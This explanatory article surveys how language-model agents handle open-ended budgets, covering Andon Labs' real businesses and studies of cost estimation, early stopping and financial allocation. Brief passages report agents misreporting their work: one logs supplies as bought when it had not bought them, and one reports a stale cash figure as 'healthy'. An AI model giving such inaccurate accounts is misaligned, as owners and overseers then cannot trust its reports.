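# Reliability of language-model agents with open-ended budgets: how they allocate resources and whether competence carries over between tasks

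## What it means to give an agent an open-ended budget

A language-model agent is a large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that runs in a loop with software tools. It acts, sees the result and acts again. Most agents get a bounded job, such as answering a question or repairing a program. Since 2025 a few companies have instead given an agent a sum of money and a goal such as "make a profit", and left it to work for weeks or months. Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, has done this with vending machines, a gift shop, a café and several radio stations. The agent has to decide what to spend the money on, and the job has no set end. It is still unclear how reliably agents can do this, and whether an agent that programs well will also run a business well.

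### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text, as a string of tokens (words or parts of words), and writes a continuation. To turn the model into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. To send an email, for example, the model writes a request that specifies the tool, the recipient and the message. Ordinary software reads the request, sends the email and adds the outcome to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next request. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). An agent running a shop might have a browser, a phone line and a bank account as well as email.

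The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the harness's core as the loop that calls the model and passes each tool request to whatever carries it out. The harness can also determine when the model runs. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that the agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm works in cycles of roughly 30 minutes. It goes through its tasks and emails, then stops until the next cycle, so the model is probably not running when a customer walks in.

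Any test of an agent measures the model and its harness together, because a harness feature can help one model and do nothing for the next. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the limit of its memory, so they made the harness clear that memory and start afresh. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so the resets served no purpose.

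The agent's memory is its context window, the text the model can take in at one step. Anything the agent needs to know about its own past must be in that window, including its instructions, the emails it has sent and the prices it has seen. Months of trading produce more text than any window can hold. Recall also gets worse before the window is full, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' design, because they relate every token to every other. A text of n tokens has about n² such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

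Developers have two common remedies for a limited context window. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window and starts a new one from the summary. With notes, the agent writes facts to a file outside the window and reads them back later. Both lose information, because nobody knows at the time of writing which details will matter a month later. The Stockholm agent ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café, and Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that its earlier orders had dropped out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Notes also help only if the agent rereads them. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a shop agent that forgot a staff policy it had written itself. A harness can prevent the loss by keeping a complete log outside the window, but the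 agent still has to consult it.

### Three tasks, and what ends them

An agent has an open-ended budget when it is given money or some other resource to spend on a broad goal, without an itemised plan or a fixed point at which the work is done.

An agent told to buy one box of a particular printer paper for at most $40 handles money but does not have to allocate it, because it has only one item to buy. Anyone can check in a minute whether it succeeded.

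An agent repairing a software bug has more choice in how it uses its budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on SWE-bench, a collection of reported bugs from public software projects, and allowed each at most 160 turns. An agent can read any files and try any approach it likes, and it can waste a lot of effort. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 12 turns on average, while Qwen3 235B took about 63. A limit on tokens would work the same way. But the task ends when the bug is fixed, and any remaining turns have no further use.

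Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco and gave an agent $100,000, a corporate card and a directive to run a retail business, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The directive let the agent choose what to sell. Every purchase is an allocation, meaning that it commits a limited resource to one use and gives up the others. Money spent on candles, for example, can't go toward wages. Rent over the full lease comes to $270,000, so the starting money would run out before the lease ended even if the agent bought nothing else. The task also has no point at which it is complete, because even after a good month the agent has to keep the shop running and pay the next month's rent.

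A budget can be open-ended even when the task has a deadline. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a vending-machine business, the agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its bank balance after one simulated year. No balance completes the task, since a larger one is always better. The run stops early if the agent goes bankrupt, which happens when it fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

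Broad goals also tend to contain more than one aim. Associated Press' *The barista is human* (2026) reports that the team in Stockholm told its agent to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the operational details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. The instructions leave open how much profit the agent should give up to be friendly.

A task's horizon is its length, measured in steps of the agent's loop, in simulated days, or in the working time a skilled person would need. The choice of unit changes how tasks compare. A run of Vending-Bench 2 covers a year in 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or about 8 to 16 a day, while a warehouse simulation by Lin and colleagues covers 24 weeks in 12 turns, one per fortnight. The Vending-Bench 2 run is about twice as long in simulated time but at least 250 times as long in steps. The number of steps matters because each step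 takes up space in the model's context window.

### Internal and external budgets

An agent uses two kinds of resource. Lin and colleagues call what its own computation consumes the internal budget, and measure it mainly in tokens. The external budget is what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time and storage space. The internal cost is the total number of tokens used across all turns, which must stay under a single cap. The external cost is a vector, with a separate total and cap for each resource. In the warehouse, these resources are dollars, weeks and "item-weeks" of occupied space, and they affect one another. More stock can bring in more revenue but takes up space, and credit provides cash this week but has to be repaid later.

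The internal and external budgets trade off too. Take an agent that is about to order $400 worth of drinks. It can accept the quote it has, or it can first spend $3 worth of tokens on finding other suppliers. Suppose the search has an even chance of turning up a price 10% lower. The expected saving is half of $40, or $20, so the search is well worth $3. On a $40 order the same search saves $2 on average and loses money. The break-even point is an order of $60:

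order value × chance of a better price × size of the discount = cost of the search

60 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 3

A real agent knows none of these numbers for certain. Before it searches, it has to guess the chance, the discount and its own token use. Delay also costs money if the machine sits empty.

In practice, running the model can be a large expense. According to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), the San Francisco shop had taken in around $20,000 after about five months, and using the model had cost about the same. A little over $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. If the sales went into the same account, roughly $60,000 had gone out of it. Five months' rent ($37,500) plus the model would account for nearly all of that and leave almost nothing for stock and two employees' wages. So Andon Labs probably covers some of these costs from outside the agent's account, and the total loss is probably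 larger than the fall in the balance.

An agent has no financial reason to save tokens that somebody else pays for, so who pays matters for its behaviour as well as for the bookkeeping. Vending-Bench 2 is designed so that the agent doesn't pay for its tokens. Andon Labs scores the final bank balance and charts the cost of each run separately. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens in a run. At an illustrative $10 per million, the output alone would cost $600 to $1,000, which is more than the $500 the agent starts with.

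### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can achieve, as its average or best result shows it. Reliability is how consistently it performs acceptably across repeated runs and changed conditions. Two agents can match on average capability and differ badly on reliability. Imagine that each runs the same small business five times, from a $500 start, with these profits:

| Run | Agent A | Agent B |
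|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $1,375 |
| 2 | $950 | $1,375 |
| 3 | $1,000 | $1,375 |
| 4 | $1,050 | $1,375 |
| 5 | $1,100 | −$500 (bankrupt) |
| Mean | $1,000 | $1,000 |

In four runs out of five, Agent B beats every one of Agent A's results, and in the other it loses everything. An investor with a hundred separate businesses might not care which agent runs them, because the totals come out about the same, but the owner of a single business should care a great deal. If each run represents a year and the risk of losing everything stays at one in five, B has a 51% chance (0.8³) of getting through a three-year lease.

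Rare failures are also hard to detect in a handful of runs. An agent that goes bankrupt one time in five will get through five runs, the number used in Vending-Bench 2, without a bankruptcy about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, describes the benchmark as aimed at reliability over long horizons, but the headline figure is the mean. The spread Andon Labs prints beside each mean helps somewhat. GPT-6 Astra is clearly ahead with $15,515 ± $1,074. Claude Opus 5 has $11,182 ± $2,094, and the older Claude Opus 4.7 has $10,937 ± $1,181. Opus 5 averages only $245 more and has nearly twice the spread, so a cautious owner could reasonably prefer Opus 4.7.

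An agent's working conditions can change simply because it has a busy day. In *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how about 25 journalists at Fortune sent an Andon Labs agent dozens of requests for supplies at once before a conference in June 2026. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference, and the supplies arrived barely in time. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs with Axel Backlund, said, "When it has a singular task, it's really good," so a test with one customer at a time would have missed the problem.

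### From a simulated machine to real premises

The subject is young, and most of the work on it comes from one company, Andon Labs. It released Vending-Bench, its first simulated vending machine, in February 2025 and put a real machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office the same year. Vending-Bench 2 then added problems like those the company had met with real machines, including late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café followed in April 2026. By May the café had made a little over $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of its original budget of about $21,000, though the Associated Press noted that much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. In June Petersson told Lichtenberg that people could hardly run the vending machine much better, but conceded that the shop and the café were messier. In September the company opened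 Pion, the platform its own businesses run on, to outsiders through a waiting list. It admitted that those businesses still lose money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Andon Labs now has a product to promote, which is a reason to discount its optimism somewhat and to give more weight to its admissions of losses.

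### What the job demands

In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the San Francisco agent reports making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders, staff schedules, the website and social media, most of them without human input. These decisions require several distinct abilities. The agent has to estimate what a piece of work will cost and notice when it is no longer worth finishing. It has to commit scarce money before it knows what will sell, and keep enough in reserve to survive a bad guess. It also has to time its stock orders, because bread that arrives too late can't be used for that day's sandwiches and surplus bread goes stale.

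The agent also needs coherence, which means keeping this week's decisions consistent with the goal, the facts and what it decided last month. If it can't do physical work, it must delegate to people or other agents and check what they did. It has to understand the purpose of its instructions. Anthropic reported that the agent in the office shop kept charging $3.00 for cola beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. The agent also has to pursue profit without cheating the people it deals with, although etailment reports that Petersson has said more ruthless models made more money in tests. Fixing a software bug requires estimating costs and, on long jobs, staying coherent. It seldom involves perishable stock, a payroll or a supplier who lies, so a high score in programming leaves many of these skills untested.

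## Estimating what a task will cost and when to stop

An agent that has started a piece of work has to keep deciding whether to finish it. Suppose a repair to a shop's website is worth $20 to the owner. The agent has already spent $15 worth of tokens on it, expects to need another $6, and has a 50% chance of succeeding. It should continue, because spending $6 will return $10 on average (0.5 × $20). The $15 doesn't affect the decision because it can't be recovered. If the chance of success falls to 20%, the average return is only $4, and the agent should stop. The agent therefore needs to know roughly what the rest of the work will cost and how likely it is to succeed. If it is too optimistic about either, it will keep spending on work it should drop.

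### Measuring budget awareness

Lin and colleagues call this ability budget awareness, and their BAGEN study of June 2026 is the most direct attempt to measure it. They define it as estimating, partway through a task, how much more budget the task needs and whether the agent can still finish. At each turn, the model either gives a lower and an upper bound on the remaining budget needed or declares the task impossible. In a pilot that asked for a single number, the models mostly guessed too low, and their answers shifted once they had seen some of the work. A range lets the model express uncertainty, and asking again each turn lets it use what it has learned.

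The researchers first let the agent do the whole task without enforcing a budget, and log what each turn costs. Then, for every turn except the last, they show the same model the log up to that point with a summary of its spending, and ask for an estimate. A run of 12 turns yields 11 estimates, each of which they can check against what the run went on to cost. They ask after the run because estimating also uses tokens, which would add to the cost being predicted. The drawback is that the estimates can't affect what the agent does, so the study doesn't test whether models would act on them.

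For runs that succeed, an interval that contains the true remaining cost scores

1 − (upper bound − lower bound) / true remaining cost

with a minimum of 0. An interval that misses the true cost scores 0, and so does "impossible". Say 1,000 tokens truly remain. The interval [800, 1,200] contains that figure and is 400 wide, so it scores 1 − 400/1,000 = 0.6. The interval [500, 900] is just as narrow but misses, so it scores 0. The interval [400, 1,600] is right but so wide that it also scores 0.

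This score can favour a narrow guess over one that reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Suppose a task is equally likely to need anywhere from 500 to 1,500 more tokens. A model that answers [500, 1,500] is always right but scores only about 0.09 on average, while one that answers [800, 1,200] is wrong 60% of the time but averages about 0.24. The models were also told to make their intervals as tight as possible, but not how often the intervals should be right. A low hit rate in this study is therefore weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems, and the direction of the misses matters more.

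### How the models did

Three of the four test environments have token budgets. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent has 2,500 tokens and can't pull a box back after a bad push. In Search-R1, it has 3,500 tokens to answer questions that take several linked searches. The third is SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs described earlier. Warehouse tests the external budget. The agent runs an electronics distributor with $500,000 in cash, no stock and five retail customers, whose demand comes from an American company's sales records. More cash is always better, so the task has no natural point of success. Lin and colleagues defined success as reaching a given amount of cash within limits on spending, time and storage space, and they chose the targets and limits so that half the recorded runs would succeed.

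The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true remaining cost.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

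No model is best in every case, and skill at a task only weakly predicts skill at estimating its cost. All five models ran with reasoning effort set to low or off, and stronger models have come out since, so the figures probably understate what an agent could do at the end of 2026.

Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment, and weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones. The models were also slow to recognise failure. On runs that went on to fail, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when stopping would save little.

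Seeing more of a run did not reliably improve models' judgments of feasibility. Gemini scored 40% in Sokoban on the first turn alone and 62% over all turns, but Qwen's score in SWE-bench fell from 48% to 35%.

Warehouse also had a rule-based baseline, which assumes the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. If the agent has spent $300,000 in 3 of 12 turns, the rule predicts another $900,000. The models mostly beat this rule at predicting storage space, especially early in a run, but the rule often predicted spending as well as they did. A harness could therefore supply the spending estimate with one line of arithmetic.

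### Why token costs are hard to predict

Part of the difficulty of estimating cost comes from the work rather than the model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 SWE-bench problems four times each. The most expensive of the four attempts typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Experts' difficulty ratings were a poor guide to token use. About 11% of the problems they expected to take over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem they rated under 15 minutes.

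Costs also grow faster than the number of turns, because the model rereads its whole context every turn. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 40,000 on the twentieth, for a total of 420,000. Over 40 turns the total is 1,640,000, so an agent that expects 20 turns and needs 40 underestimates its token use nearly fourfold. Providers charge much less for text the model has already processed, but rereading was still the largest expense when Bai and colleagues broke down the bills of Claude Sonnet 4.5. BAGEN leaves reread text out of its token counts, so the models it tested had an easier quantity to predict.

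Bai and colleagues also let each agent look around the code and then asked it to estimate its token use before it began the task. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the predictions accounted for at most about 15% of the variation. All eight models guessed too low. Claude Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2's estimate took less than 6% of the tokens it used on the task.

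In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain the true cost 90% of the time, which removes the ambiguity in BAGEN's instructions. The models were overconfident, but less so once they had seen part of the run. Their ranges contained the true cost 52.7% of the time before the task began and 77.0% of the time partway through.

The same study tested a small statistical forecaster built from records of earlier runs. It tracks how many calls each stretch of work takes and how much text it leaves for later calls to re-read. For example, a 5,000-token file opened with 30 calls still to go adds 150,000 tokens to the total. The forecaster's ranges contained the true token total 82.0% of the time at the start, partly because they were about twice as wide as the model's, and 91.2% of the time partway through. Its single guess at the start was hardly better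 than the model's. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench, the forecaster was off by 144,000 tokens on average and the model by 152,000. Partway through, the errors were 80,000 and 126,000. Nobody seems able to predict token use accurately before a run starts, but ordinary software makes better use of the evidence from a run in progress than the model does.

The forecaster needs records of similar work. On a kind of task it had never seen, its mid-run error was 47% larger than the model's own, and only after 20 examples of that kind was it 15% smaller. The forecaster therefore suits a company that fixes hundreds of bugs a week better than a shop agent, which may negotiate a lease or look for a plumber only once. Where past records are missing, a short trial may help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a cheap probe can predict the cost of a new coding task, and that a more careful specification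 substantially cuts the cost of some tasks.

### Stopping early

By default, agents tend to use more tokens on problems they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used up to half a million more tokens on each unsolved problem than on each solved one, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. In expensive runs, much of the extra spending went on reopening and re-editing the same files. For a given problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off.

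Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if a harness ended each run the first time the model answered "impossible". This would save between 28% (Opus 4.7) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens spent on failed runs, and would lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. False alarms made up 2.2% of Opus 4.7's estimates and 6.6% of GPT-5.2's.

They describe this as a large saving at low risk, but that depends on what a success is worth. If 100 tasks cost $5 each and 30 of them fail, halving the cost of the failures saves $75. If stopping early also loses 3 successes, it saves money overall only when each success is worth less than about $25. A bug fix that saves a programmer an afternoon is worth far more than that, so whoever needs the fix should let the agent keep running. Stopping early makes more sense for cheap, plentiful tasks, or for an agent that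 is rarely wrong when it judges a task impossible.

How often the rule is wrong varies a lot between environments. On SWE-bench it saved 7% to 51% of the tokens on failed runs with no false alarms. On Search-R1 it saved almost nothing for most models, whose runs end after a few turns anyway. Warehouse had the largest savings, 42% to 91%, but also 545 of the study's 562 false alarms. That is discouraging, because Warehouse is the environment most like a business. The test's design may explain some of the false alarms. For runs that could reach their target, the researchers set the spending and storage limits at most 20% above what the run really used, so many of these runs came close to the limits.

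A harness can also stop a run based on a forecast of its token use, without asking the model. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 coding runs and compared a fixed token limit with one that accounted for their forecaster's latest estimate. The forecast-based limit used 21.3% fewer tokens, and the same share of runs finished. In the replay, they did not check whether the finished runs had fixed the bug.

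### What training improved

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates in Sokoban, starting with supervised fine-tuning (training on examples with correct answers). Before training, the model judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time on a test where always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to about 90%. The researchers conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly lacked the right answer format, which is plausible given how far below chance it started.

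Estimating the amount was harder. The share of intervals containing the true cost rose from 10.5% to 47% after fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers. Even then, the midpoint of the interval was off by more than 28% in half of the estimates. Training on very wide intervals raised the share above 90%, but the midpoint of a typical interval was then off by about 170%, too inaccurate for planning.

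Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model learned to answer "impossible" every time. A correct "impossible" earned a reward of 0.2, while a tight interval around the true cost earned up to 1.8. When half the cases are feasible, always answering "impossible" earns 0.1 on average, which is the best a model can do until it can produce good intervals. Fine-tuning the model first makes its intervals good enough to earn the larger reward at least sometimes.

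The gains also depended on the task, and little of what the model learned on one task carried over to another. After training on Warehouse, 78.5% of its intervals for money contained the true cost, and their midpoints were typically off by 16%. After training on SWE-bench, none of its intervals contained the true value, and it judged feasibility correctly only 29% of the time. So training helped least with coding, which used the most tokens of the four tasks.

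### Working within a known budget

An agent can also fail by stopping too soon. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave web-search agents separate limits on searches and page visits. With a limit of 10 each, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% of the questions on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions. With a limit of 100 each, it answered 12.6%. It used little of the extra allowance, averaging about 14 searches and one or two page visits per question. The agent stopped when it had an answer that looked good enough or when it got stuck, and nothing in its context showed how much of its allowance was left.

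The proposed remedy, Budget Tracker, adds a short note after every tool result saying how many uses the agent has made and how many remain. It also includes advice at the start on how to behave at different budget levels. With the tracker and an allowance of 10, the agent scored 12.8%, about the same as the plain agent with an allowance of 100, and cost 31.3% less. With the tracker and an allowance of 100, it scored 14.6%.

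BATS, a fuller system from the same study, uses the remaining budget to plan and to check answers. The agent keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried, including dead ends, so that it doesn't repeat searches. When it proposes an answer, a checking step compares it with each condition in the question. The agent then accepts the answer, investigates further, or abandons that line of search, depending partly on how much budget is left. BATS scored 24.6%, against 12.6% for the plain agent with the same budget.

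According to the study's other results, 2 of those 12 points come from telling the agent its budget, about 4 from planning and checking, and the remaining 6 from starting new attempts with whatever budget is left after the agent has accepted an answer. Using up the budget is sensible on a test where unused searches are worth nothing. An agent running a shop has other uses for the money, so it would need to judge whether one more attempt is worth the price, and neither system gives it that information.

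More attempts also help little when each one is much like the last. In *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions by searching Wikipedia. The baseline makes as many separate attempts as the budget allows and takes the most common answer. Raising the budget from 5 tool calls to 20 improved Qwen3-30B's score only from 28.9% to 29.3%, because the model kept making the same mistakes. The other model tested, GPT-OSS-20B, varies more between attempts and improved from 19.4% to 33.4%.

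Their own method, Budget-Aware Value Tree search, keeps several partly finished lines of research open at once. After each step the model rates how much that step added, and a formula in the harness picks which line to extend. A line with value V has a chance of selection proportional to

V^(1/r)

where r is the fraction of the budget remaining. Take two lines with values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the whole budget left, r is 1 and the better line has a 67% chance of selection. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4 and the chance is 94%. The agent explores while it can afford to, then concentrates on its best lead.

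With 5 tool calls, this method scored 33.8% on GPT-OSS-20B, slightly more than the baseline scored with 20. With 10 calls, the baseline scored 26.8%, a tree search that chose lines of research at random 21.5%, a tree search that used ratings 30.9%, and the full method, which adds the budget formula, 38.8%. So branching at random did worse than not branching at all. Li and colleagues also prove that with a large enough budget, the search will very probably reach an answer that passes its own ratings. Their proof assumes that some line of research makes steady progress, and it doesn't show that the answer is correct.

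Agents can also have limited time, and token count is a poor measure of time spent when a tool is slow. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, gave models three quarters of their usual time for reasoning problems and a timer they could consult. GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of one set of mathematics problems in time, and it used a tool on just 8% of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 consulted the timer on every problem in a harder set but still finished only a third in time. After training that rewarded good use of the time allowed, an 8-billion-parameter model finished 53% of the harder set in time, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B without that training.

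How long an agent should think before acting also depends on how long each action takes. In a text adventure game where actions had instant results, an 8-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one because it made more moves in the same time. When each action took about 50 seconds, the larger model did best. An agent that waits a day for a supplier's reply faces a much longer delay, so it should think more carefully about each email and send fewer.

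### Bills in real use

Outside experiments, the evidence on runaway costs is mostly anecdotal. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2026), gives the best first-hand account in *AI makes mistakes, too*. Albergotti asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to revive an old project, then travelled in Europe for two weeks while the agent repeatedly went over the same data. Another $5 of credit was added automatically each time it ran out, more than 20 times on some days, and the bill came to just under $500. Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner* reports that the head of a software company ran up $1,000 in a weekend of coding with Claude, on an account that topped up automatically by $1,000 at a time.

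In both cases the user had a bounded task in mind, but automatic payments gave it an open-ended budget. A spending limit, which Albergotti recommends, would have contained the loss even if the model didn't track its budget. But a fixed limit applies equally to an agent stuck in a loop and one a few steps from finishing, so a limit low enough to stop the loop early will also cut off some long jobs that were going well.

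## Committing scarce money when the outcome is uncertain

A spending limit caps how much an agent can lose, but the agent still has to choose what to buy. Each choice has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative it rules out. Suppose an agent running a shop has $400 and expects a profit of $60 from spending it on candles or $90 from spending it on drinks. Buying candles looks worthwhile, but the expected profit is $30 lower than from buying drinks.

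Holding cash is sometimes the best use of it. Suppose an agent running a shop earns 20% on whatever it spends on stock, so keeping $150 in reserve costs $30 in lost profit. The shop's fridge has a one-in-five chance of breaking before more money comes in. The repair costs $150, and without it the shop loses $600. The reserve saves $450 one time in five, or $90 on average, which is three times the $30 it costs. An agent that compares only the returns on purchases would never keep a reserve, because idle cash earns nothing.

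Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, distinguish allocating resources from reacting well to the present situation. When an agent reacts, for example by selling a share after bad news, the result usually shows soon. Allocation commits resources the agent may want later, so whether it chose well depends on events it can't yet see. Most earlier financial tests had agents trade shares or answer questions about companies, and an agent can do both well without rationing anything.

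### Running a lender's finances for 11 years

Han and colleagues built EnterpriseArena to test allocation directly. The agent acts as the finance chief of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. New loans use up cash immediately but earn interest later, so the lender can run out of cash even when its business looks healthy.

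At the start of each month, the agent's conversation history resets and it sees its five most recent notes. It can make up to 20 tool calls to check the cash balance, read internal records, study past market data or run a forecast on assumptions it supplies. It then takes one action: close the books, ask for funds or pass. Closing the books turns the company's raw records into accurate financial statements. Until the agent does this, the records it reads may be out of date. The simulator then advances one month, with random changes to the company's margins and customer growth. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

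A request for funds can be for equity (selling new shares) or debt. Its chance of success is a base rate set by market conditions, multiplied by a factor for the company. For equity the factor is 0.75ⁿ, where n is the number of earlier successful rounds, so after three successes it is down to 0.42. For debt it is

max(0, 1 − 1.5 × max(0, L − 0.5))

where L is the ratio of debt to equity. There is no penalty up to a ratio of 0.5, but at 0.8 the factor is 0.55, and at about 1.17 borrowing becomes impossible. A successful request brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. Debt then costs interest every month and has to be repaid.

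A company that survives all 132 months scores

5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls

Tool calls are therefore cheap. An agent gives up more when it uses its action for the month to get information, since an agent that closes the books can't ask for funds that month. But closing the books costs no money, so an agent that would otherwise pass loses nothing by closing them instead, and passing nearly always wastes the month.

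### Who survived

Han and colleagues tested 11 models and report that 16% of runs survived. Five models did not survive any of their runs. The 16% matches 8 survivals in 50 runs, which seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed separately at 50%. The table shows some of the models alongside two human finance professionals who played the same simulation.

| | Survived | Mean score | Months asking for funds | Months closing books | Months passing |
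|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | $152.2M | 3.4% | 94.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $78.8M | 13.5% | 28.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $26.1M | 7.2% | 10.0% | 82.9% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $29.2M | 8.0% | 9.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $20.0M | 4.1% | 26.4% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $16.0M | 5.2% | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $0 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 99.1% |

The experts closed the books almost every month, asked for funds only four or five times each, and succeeded about three times. They built up more than $150 million within the first 20 months. Most of the failed agents ran out of cash between months 40 and 60, when outside conditions worsened for the company.

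The comparison probably overstates the experts' skill. Two finance professionals checked the simulator's results before the tests, and they had the same lengths of experience (over 8 and over 14 years) as the two experts who played. If the same two people did both, they may have known when the downturn would come.

### Asking before the money runs out

The agents that failed mostly asked too late or not at all. In the GPT-5.4 run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the agent noticed in the first month that new loans were draining the company's cash. It then ran a forecast using the tool's default assumptions, saw that projected cash doubled, and dropped the concern. For the next 26 months it passed every time. By month 58 the company had $0.55 million left, which the agent could have checked with one tool call. Instead it wrote that cash was "healthy at $6.3M", the previous month's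 figure. The company went bankrupt a month later.

Qwen3.5-397B failed despite doing a lot of analysis. In the run described, it made 25 forecasts in months 1 to 17 and never opened the internal financial records. It settled on a strategy of 3% growth while its loan portfolio was shrinking. None of the three available actions sets the growth rate, so the agent seems to have changed an assumption in its forecast and treated that as a change to the business. It did not ask for emergency funds until month 33, when it had $261,000 left.

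How early should an agent ask? Runway is the number of months a company can operate before its cash runs out. Suppose each request has a 50% chance of success, the agent makes one request a month, and one success is enough to save the company. The chance of at least one success in four requests is

1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94

If the money can take six months to arrive, the company needs about ten months of runway when it starts asking, because the requests take another four.

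That allows for the longest delay every time. In EnterpriseArena the delay is equally likely to be anything from one to six months. An agent that asks every month has about a 99% chance of getting money in time with ten months of runway, 78% with six and 24% with three.

The calculation assumes that requests succeed or fail independently and that the odds stay the same. Neither is likely in a recession, because whatever makes investors refuse in March will probably make them refuse in April. If each request's chance of success falls to 25%, the agent needs ten requests for a 94% chance of at least one success, which requires about 16 months of runway. So it's much safer to raise money while conditions are good, even if the company doesn't need it yet.

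A harness could supply a rule for this. *Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, tested partly on EnterpriseArena, that stores such rules outside the model and has a language model turn the relevant ones into advice at each step. One illustrative rule is to ask for funds early, once the projected runway falls below a safety buffer, and not to make a second request while one is pending. Waiting for each answer avoids taking on too much debt but can be dangerous when cash is short. EnterpriseArena reveals the outcome of a request only after a delay, so four consecutive requests could take 28 months.

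### Why a small model beat a large one

Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, survived four of its five runs, while Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion, survived only one. Han and colleagues say the smaller model did better because it stayed engaged. It closed the books regularly, kept asking for funds after month 60 and built a cash buffer that peaked at about $100 million. In the first 27 months of the run they compare with GPT-5.4's, it made 47 tool calls to GPT-5.4's 11, asked for funds four times and closed the books five times.

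A general tendency to act could explain the small model's result as well as better planning could. Early in that run, it judged the company's risk to be low. It made its first request by month 3 to expand the loan portfolio, and the money later protected the company from a downturn the model may not have foreseen. Only about a quarter of its requests succeeded, compared with three quarters of the experts'.

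Chance could also explain some of the result. If five survivals were spread at random over ten runs, with five runs per model, one of the models would get at least four of them about 21% of the time. The result is a good reason not to assume that a larger model will manage money better, but it is weak evidence that a small one is safer.

### Would another simulator reward different habits?

EnterpriseArena may reward the policy of raising a lot of money early and holding it. Every run uses the same real economic data from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised, so the bad months always come at the same point. A different order of good and bad years might favour a different policy.

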